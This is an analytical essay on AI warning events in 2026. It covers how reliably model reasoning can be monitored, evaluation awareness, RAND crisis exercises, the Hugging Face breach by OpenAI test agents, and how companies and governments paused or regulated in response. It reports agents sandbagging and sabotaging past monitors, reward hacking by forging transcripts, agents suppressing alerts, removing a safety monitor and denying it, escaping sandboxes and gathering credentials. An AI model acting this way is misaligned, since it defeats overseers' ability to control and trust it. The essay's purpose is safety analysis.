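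Monitoring a model's reasoning has become less reliable within a year or so. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In March 2026, OpenAI published a reassuring result (Bishop, 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*). The company gave 13 models simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. The models could not follow them reliably, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide a plan.

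Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out certain acts of sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. The model's safety documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that the decline in monitorability appears across most lengths of output.

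OpenAI gives several reasons not to overinterpret this. The worst results come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, so the risk may apply mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. These points are reasonable for Astra but less reassuring about later models if the trend continues, and OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously.

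OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often monitors notice. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 cases, but they caught only 40 from Astra. Astra might have misbehaved 50 times and been caught at the same rate, or misbehaved 100 times and been caught at half the rate.

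A test that judges a model by its actions, regardless of what it wrote beforehand, avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of this kind, built by the company after the Hugging Face attack, that gives models difficult or impossible tasks. Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Forkast also reports that monitors which see only a model's actions work better on Astra than on Sol. The improvement in behaviour is therefore probably real, at least in situations like those OpenAI tested.

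But actions can reveal danger later than reasoning does. A monitor that watches actions can detect a break-in once it starts. It has less evidence if every action looks legitimate, as when an AI designs its successor and quietly favours its own goals. Forkast adds that two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, have expressed deep concern about the decline. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has warned that designs that move more of the reasoning outside readable text could destroy the ability to monitor it. In the scenario "Unstable Pause", a shift to such designs leaves safety research behind.

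### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length, according to Forkast.

Test results still have some value. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test cases, and researchers discard the 411 in which it shows signs of recognising the test. If the other 589 were truly convincing, they would still be good evidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 200 similar situations. But researchers can count only the recognition they can see, and a model that reveals less in its reasoning might recognise more tests than they count. Even a failure rate of 1 in 200 could be dangerous in a system that performs millions of tasks.

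On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The note tells readers to consider the test results together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. Astra is a real product with the same problem as the worked example, since nobody knows how often the tests would catch the kind of failure that matters most.

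In October, agents interfered with the monitoring itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one suppressed security alerts during a coding task on 3 October. Another removed a safety monitor three days later and then wrongly denied it. OpenAI found both cases and disclosed them on 20 October, much faster than in the Medicare case. It also found several agents that had started software with monitoring switched off, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

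Both agents had interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation, and it is testing whether its models tend to look for reasons to avoid oversight. If the agents were only careless, better engineering may be enough to keep the monitors running. If they do tend to avoid oversight, future models will probably become better at it, and people will catch a smaller share of what they do.

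## Will officials and companies agree on what happened?

OpenAI reported what its agents had done to their monitors in October, but it could not explain why. The right response depends on the cause. If the model tends to avoid oversight, its developer should probably stop using it until researchers understand the tendency. If an unclear instruction misled the agents, the developer can rewrite it. If a human intruder was steering them, the developer needs better security, and if the intruder worked for a rival state, the government may want to retaliate.

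Which future follows a warning event depends on how people interpret it, and the same records may fit several interpretations. AI 2027 makes interpretation fairly easy, because its committee knows whose model it is dealing with and argues only about what the evidence means. RAND has tested a harder case, in which officials don't know who or what has attacked them.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

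RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put officials and analysts in a crisis meeting after an AI-related shock. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four sessions of one scenario, which they ran over two months from spring 2025.

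Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The story took place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power suppliers. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. The briefing does not identify the attacker. All four groups debated who was responsible, and their recommendations depended on the answer.

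| Presumed culprit | What participants favoured | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Close partner |

Smith and colleagues call these responses incompatible. The US could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on network security. A wrong guess would also be hard to undo. If the US blamed China for an attack by a rogue AI, it would alienate a country whose help it needed while the AI kept spreading.

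Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But every group doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale, and participants wanted to know which ones to switch off first.

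A calculation with invented numbers illustrates when officials should act on their best guess about the culprit. Suppose a response aimed at the right culprit has an 80% chance of containing the crisis, a response aimed at the wrong one has a 10% chance, and no-regret measures alone have a 40% chance. If officials think the leading suspect is guilty with probability *p*, a response aimed at that suspect succeeds with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). This is better than no-regret measures alone only if *p* is above about 43%. With three suspects, the probability for the most likely one may be below that.

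If further attacks are on the way, holding back becomes less attractive. If the no-regret measures then had only a 30% chance of success, the threshold would fall to about 29%, and officials would do better to pick a culprit even if all three suspects were equally likely. This calculation leaves out the harm of attacking an innocent nuclear power, which should raise the threshold a great deal. Still, participants reasoned similarly, saying that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive and disruptive action.

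### When the briefing names the culprit

In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals, and the agents don't communicate.

All four groups now wanted international cooperation, including with China, and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for such a crisis. They also wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks that any joint response would rely on.

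Participants still disagreed after the culprit was named. In both groups that discussed what to tell the public, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Participants also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, so they wanted ways to deter the same governments whose help they were seeking.

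Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five "playbooks" (prepared response plans) that participants wanted, none of which is a way to slow AI development. One playbook would do roughly the opposite, because some participants in every session argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require quickly developing and deploying AI for cyberdefence. Officials who agree that an AI has escaped human control may therefore still decide that they need to deploy more AI.

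The exercise has several limits as evidence. The designers wrote the second turn in advance, so the culprit was always a rogue AI, whatever participants had recommended a week earlier, and participants never saw the consequences of retaliating against China. The briefing also gave participants a certainty that real intelligence agencies could seldom offer after a week. The designers chose to emphasise loss of control and changed the scenario slightly between sessions.

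The groups also differed in who took part. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and 11 of those 17 were in the last session. Nine of the 12 participants in the third session were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues describe the discussions from notetakers' records and report no votes, so the exercise can't show how a real committee would divide. The finding that the response depends on the culprit is more reliable, because it appeared in every session and follows largely from what the options require of China.

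### Which events pushed players to cooperate or compete

In Robot Insurgency, a suspected Chinese attack pushed players towards confrontation, and a rogue AI pushed them towards cooperation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions of a RAND scenario that starts with a US intelligence report that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed the threshold to AGI and asks the government for support.

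Participants responded to the same news in opposite ways. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its programme or speed up the American one, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead, and those who thought it would were more willing to bypass normal government procedures. Their beliefs about AI before the crisis therefore shaped how they interpreted the news, and members of a real committee would probably disagree in similar ways about a warning event.

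In the Viral Uplift scenario, AI helps to cause a disaster without acting on its own. Someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants. A central question was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people and states that might misuse them. Participants' answers depended partly on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it.

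Participants in the exercises gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against any outbreak but would not change AI models. Governments in the Take-off scenario respond to an engineered virus in much the same way. The exercises make that response more believable, though people on both sides of the argument could also accept better surveillance.

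Girven names another scenario, Cyber Surprise, among those for which RAND planned a report, but gives no results for it. A related series of exercises in Europe shows how officials can lose time before they choose any response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. A competing model then appears with similar abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone can download.

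The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. A government in that position has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames only the criminals. The company leaders on AI 2027's committee have a similar reason to doubt that their model is misaligned.

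### Five days of blaming an attacker

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders a real case to interpret. On 16 July the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company did not yet know whose system it was.

The press assumed that hackers were using the agents. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* discussed whether "the attackers" had used a commercial model or one without restrictions. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) wrote of "the attacker's agents". This assumption was reasonable, since people had directed earlier cyberattacks. A day later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had broken out of a test.

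The correction came five days after the first announcement, a little faster than in Robot Insurgency. But it came because the developer recognised its own agents and said so. A state or criminal group that lost control of an AI might keep quiet, leaving investigators to rely on the kind of technical evidence that RAND's participants wished they could analyse faster.

Some people saw the intrusion as evidence about China even though it came from an American company. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats it as one of several signs that the US needs stronger cyberdefences. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, CSIS ran a tabletop exercise for members of two congressional committees. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The inference that a hostile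 government could use similar agents is reasonable, but it supports competition with China, whereas a developer's loss of control over its agents supports restraint.

### What the agents were trying to do

By August nobody doubted whose agents they were, but people still disagreed about their motives. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

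In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed how the agents came to attack Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce correct answers without breaking into anything. But they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine or to erase the evidence of cheating. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

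Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers, but OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. The two accounts overlap more than these statements suggest, since OpenAI also says that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag because of their reasoning about the scorer. Both accounts describe reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

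The difference in emphasis still affects the remedy. If agents are looking for answers, a developer can keep the answers out of reach. If they are trying to learn how their work will be checked, hiding the answers does not remove the motive, and every new check may become another target. The agents also studied how to alter their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts assessed. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which fits OpenAI's finding that the agents made little effort to deceive human reviewers, but a false transcript could also mislead a human investigator.

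### A misconfigured test or a misaligned system

People who blame the test have good evidence. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for other methods, and a shared package service they used to install software let them communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws familiar security lessons, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and limiting what stolen credentials can do. It argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

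The missing product safeguards mattered too. When OpenAI later tested models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

But a faulty test doesn't explain why the agents continued after they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. The test made the attack possible but not inevitable, since other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

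The model's training helps explain its behaviour. OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI's technical report accordingly has separate chapters on lessons for security and for alignment.

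The two explanations are compatible if each describes one of several causes. The test gave the model a motive and an opportunity, and the model was disposed to act on them. If either the test conditions or the disposition had been absent, an attack on this scale would have been much less likely. The explanations conflict when someone claims that fixing the test is enough. OpenAI's later comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra counts against that claim, because only Sol went beyond its authorised target. If the conditions were the same, the difference must come largely from the models.

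Product safeguards might not have been enough either. If they had reduced the 700 attackers by a factor of 100, seven would have remained. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the reduction in a separate test and the agents influenced one another. With fewer agents, the group might never have formed. But a single agent started the board that the others joined, so even a few could have caused trouble.

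A model that pursues a passing score by any means is misaligned even if it has no long-term plans. These agents resembled Agent-4 in AI 2027 in treating rules as obstacles to success, but investigators have reported no sign that they planned to control their successors, as Agent-4 did.

The evidence is least complete for the events that might point to something more serious. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. From 13 to 19 July, agents broke into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. This looks more like power-seeking than looking up an answer does, although the agents may still have wanted only to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues could not help settle this because their investigation did not cover the break-in at OpenAI.

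### Who can settle the argument

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", so the company and its critics agree that it was serious, but they disagree about what kind of problem it revealed. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI still regards the problem as mostly "prosaic" and is wrong to do so. It also criticizes the technical report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning, though OpenAI's accompanying post quotes some. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence by one of the three outside investigators, goes further and calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

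Outsiders have difficulty judging between these views because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so numerous and long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, while writing it, they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

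A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to these terms and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR has also called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

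The August reports came out 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, which is more than a third of the response window in AI 2027's race ending.

OpenAI could begin making changes before people agreed on the cause, because the main remedies did not conflict. It could both isolate its tests better and train models to stop when a task is impossible. RAND's players, by contrast, could not treat China as both an enemy and a partner. Disagreement about the cause matters more to a developer when only one explanation supports an expensive measure. For example, an executive who blames the test will pay for better isolation but may see little reason to stop training the model.

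## Will those in charge slow down?

Executives and officials can agree that an AI system is dangerous and still decide to keep developing it. Stopping is sure to hurt them immediately, whereas the disaster they might prevent is uncertain and would hurt everybody. Even so, several AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 after their models misbehaved. No government required the pauses, and most ended within weeks.

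### What the deciders stand to lose

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls deliberate slowing "capability restraint" and treats it as a separate requirement for safety, alongside progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risks. A company could therefore understand a danger well and still be unwilling to slow down.

Slowing down is harder for a company with a close rival. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses numbers to illustrate the reasoning, in defence of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds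 it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

This argument has two weaknesses. Every company can believe that it is the safest, but at most one is right. The comparison also leaves out a future in which everyone slows down. If slowing down together had a 90% chance of turning out well, every company should prefer it, but none could bring it about alone.

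The downside of stopping also depends on how far behind the rival is and what it would do next. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months and argues that Chinese developers rely so heavily on following American ones that the US could probably slow down without losing its lead. Even if that is correct, it affects the decision only if decision-makers believe it.

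Ambiguous evidence adds to the difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would be 20 times as bad for a decision-maker as a pause. If pausing would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile once the probability of disaster exceeds 5%. If rivals would carry on, so that pausing alone prevents only one such disaster in ten, the threshold rises to 50%. If the decision-maker would also lose power by pausing, and this makes a pause twice as bad, the threshold reaches 100% and no evidence is enough. The committee members in AI 2027 are close to this position, since they have a rival two months behind and their own power at stake.

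But public anger, liability and fear give those in charge reasons to pause. If these offset half of what they would otherwise lose by pausing, the 50% threshold in the example would fall to 25%.

Liability should grow after a warning event, because a company can no longer claim the harm was unforeseeable. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit should deter a costly accident better than a catastrophe.

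Fear among employees can influence what a company does. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi observes that many people became far more alarmed as they learned about the attack on Hugging Face, partly because of what it revealed about supervision at AI companies. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed by late November that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Companies compete for these employees, and Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practices.

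### When disasters change policy

Political scientists have studied a similar question about governments for decades. John Kingdon interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he describes three "streams" that usually run separately. People notice problems, specialists develop solutions, and the political mood changes. A new policy becomes likely when the three come together, which Kingdon calls a policy window. A disaster can help open one, but it usually has little effect unless it confirms an existing worry or follows similar events. The window may also close before anyone has agreed on a solution.

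Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls them potential focusing events because many change nothing. Earthquakes tended to produce more discussion of new policy than hurricanes, because seismologists and engineers were an organised group that could use each disaster to argue for measures it already favoured. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led to a new American law within about 17 months, after Congress had failed to agree on one for more than a decade.

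Birkland's definition also requires that the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. A laboratory's discovery of scheming would not qualify until somebody made it public, as the whistleblower does in AI 2027.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a good comparison for AI, because it frightened people without killing anyone. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. As a result, about half of the reactor's core melted, but little radiation escaped.

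An earlier warning came in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there made a similar mistake. The reactor was running at low power and came to no harm, and only specialists heard about the event. Engineers at the company that had supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident in Pennsylvania.

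Everyone heard about the second event, and the response was fast. President Carter appointed a commission within two weeks, and it reported in October 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stopped granting operating licences for about a year. Power companies founded their own safety institute that December. In August 1980 the NRC adopted a rule requiring emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. A task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended that ten-mile zone in December 1978, three months before the accident.

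The response also had limits. Most other American reactors kept running, and the commission did not recommend a moratorium on new ones. Power companies ordered no new reactors for decades afterwards, but orders had fallen sharply before the accident, so the accident can explain only part of the decline.

Three Mile Island's other reactor, Unit 1, was undamaged and already shut down for refuelling when the accident happened in 1979. Its owner could not decide alone when to restart it. It needed the NRC's permission, and the reactor did not run again until October 1985. Lawsuits account for much of the delay, so not all of those six years went to safety work.

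AI had no equivalent of the NRC in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In Kingdon's terms, people had noticed the problem before specialists had finished a solution. Plans for checking models before release were further along. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry standards body. Hassabis's proposal appeared on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

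### What the companies paused

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it weakened that pledge by adopting a safety policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time.

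Anthropic held back a powerful model, Mythos, from February to June. In October Amodei wrote that the delay had probably used up much of the company's several-month lead, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* from Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter. A company may hold back without a binding promise to do so, but its rivals cannot count on it.

**OpenAI's first pause.** After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that let them execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the decision only partly to the attack. The other reason it gives is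 early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that much of the company's work continued, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold so it could first collect more evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted that run on 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra six days later.

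Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that a dangerous capability requires. New evidence can justify new rules, but limits constrain a company less if it can revise them when a model reaches them.

Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during security tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

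On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second pause, and it was wider than the first. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

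The second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI used teams of agents to test its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It also barred internet access for the training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

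OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself, and outsiders could have thought throughout it that training was still suspended. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that they, too, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

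One of the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring did so on 3 October, two days after the restart. This suggests that OpenAI used the 11 days mostly to repair the barriers around its models, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon. OpenAI had not explained why the models tried to get past barriers, and it still could not after the October incidents.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable.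 The rule does not apply to safety research.

Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the delay. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's pauses about how developers respond to warning events, although a year of incidents probably made it easier to justify.

| Company and period | What stopped | What carried on | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Training resumed by 18 August |
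| OpenAI, to 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller runs to study the models' behaviour | The run restarted, and Astra's release began on 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier RL environments | Product releases | The RL pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | OpenAI repaired its defences and resumed |
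| OpenAI, from late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Frontier training, from 1 October | OpenAI shelved the October date |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Other research and development | Due to end in January unless Anthropic extends it |

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, before Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

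### What governments did

In the AI 2027 scenario, government employees sit on the committee that decides whether to slow down. In 2026, the companies made that decision alone, then asked governments to take over part of it.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls this a rare moment of agreement between the main companies but adds that other forces were still pushing for speed.

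In late September, President Trump said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Associated Press. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

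The talks with China produced more contact but no limit on development. In September, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also have a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

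RAND's players wished they had a channel of this kind when they could not tell a Chinese attack from one by a rogue AI. It could help two governments agree on what has happened, but it gives neither a reason to stop.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. That day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) report. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the two countries were still competing.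 Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records China's objections.

On 30 November the companies tried again. In his second essay, Amodei proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators with almost the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to block training or release when safety has not kept up with capability. To limit the speed of self-improvement, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative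 to people. Ya Libnan reports that Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new law had passed. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were shaping rules to suit themselves. He argued that they could easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make many small models could not. The cost to those firms is real, and lawmakers could reduce it by exempting small models. But Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, so the dispute over who should pay is also about which systems are dangerous.

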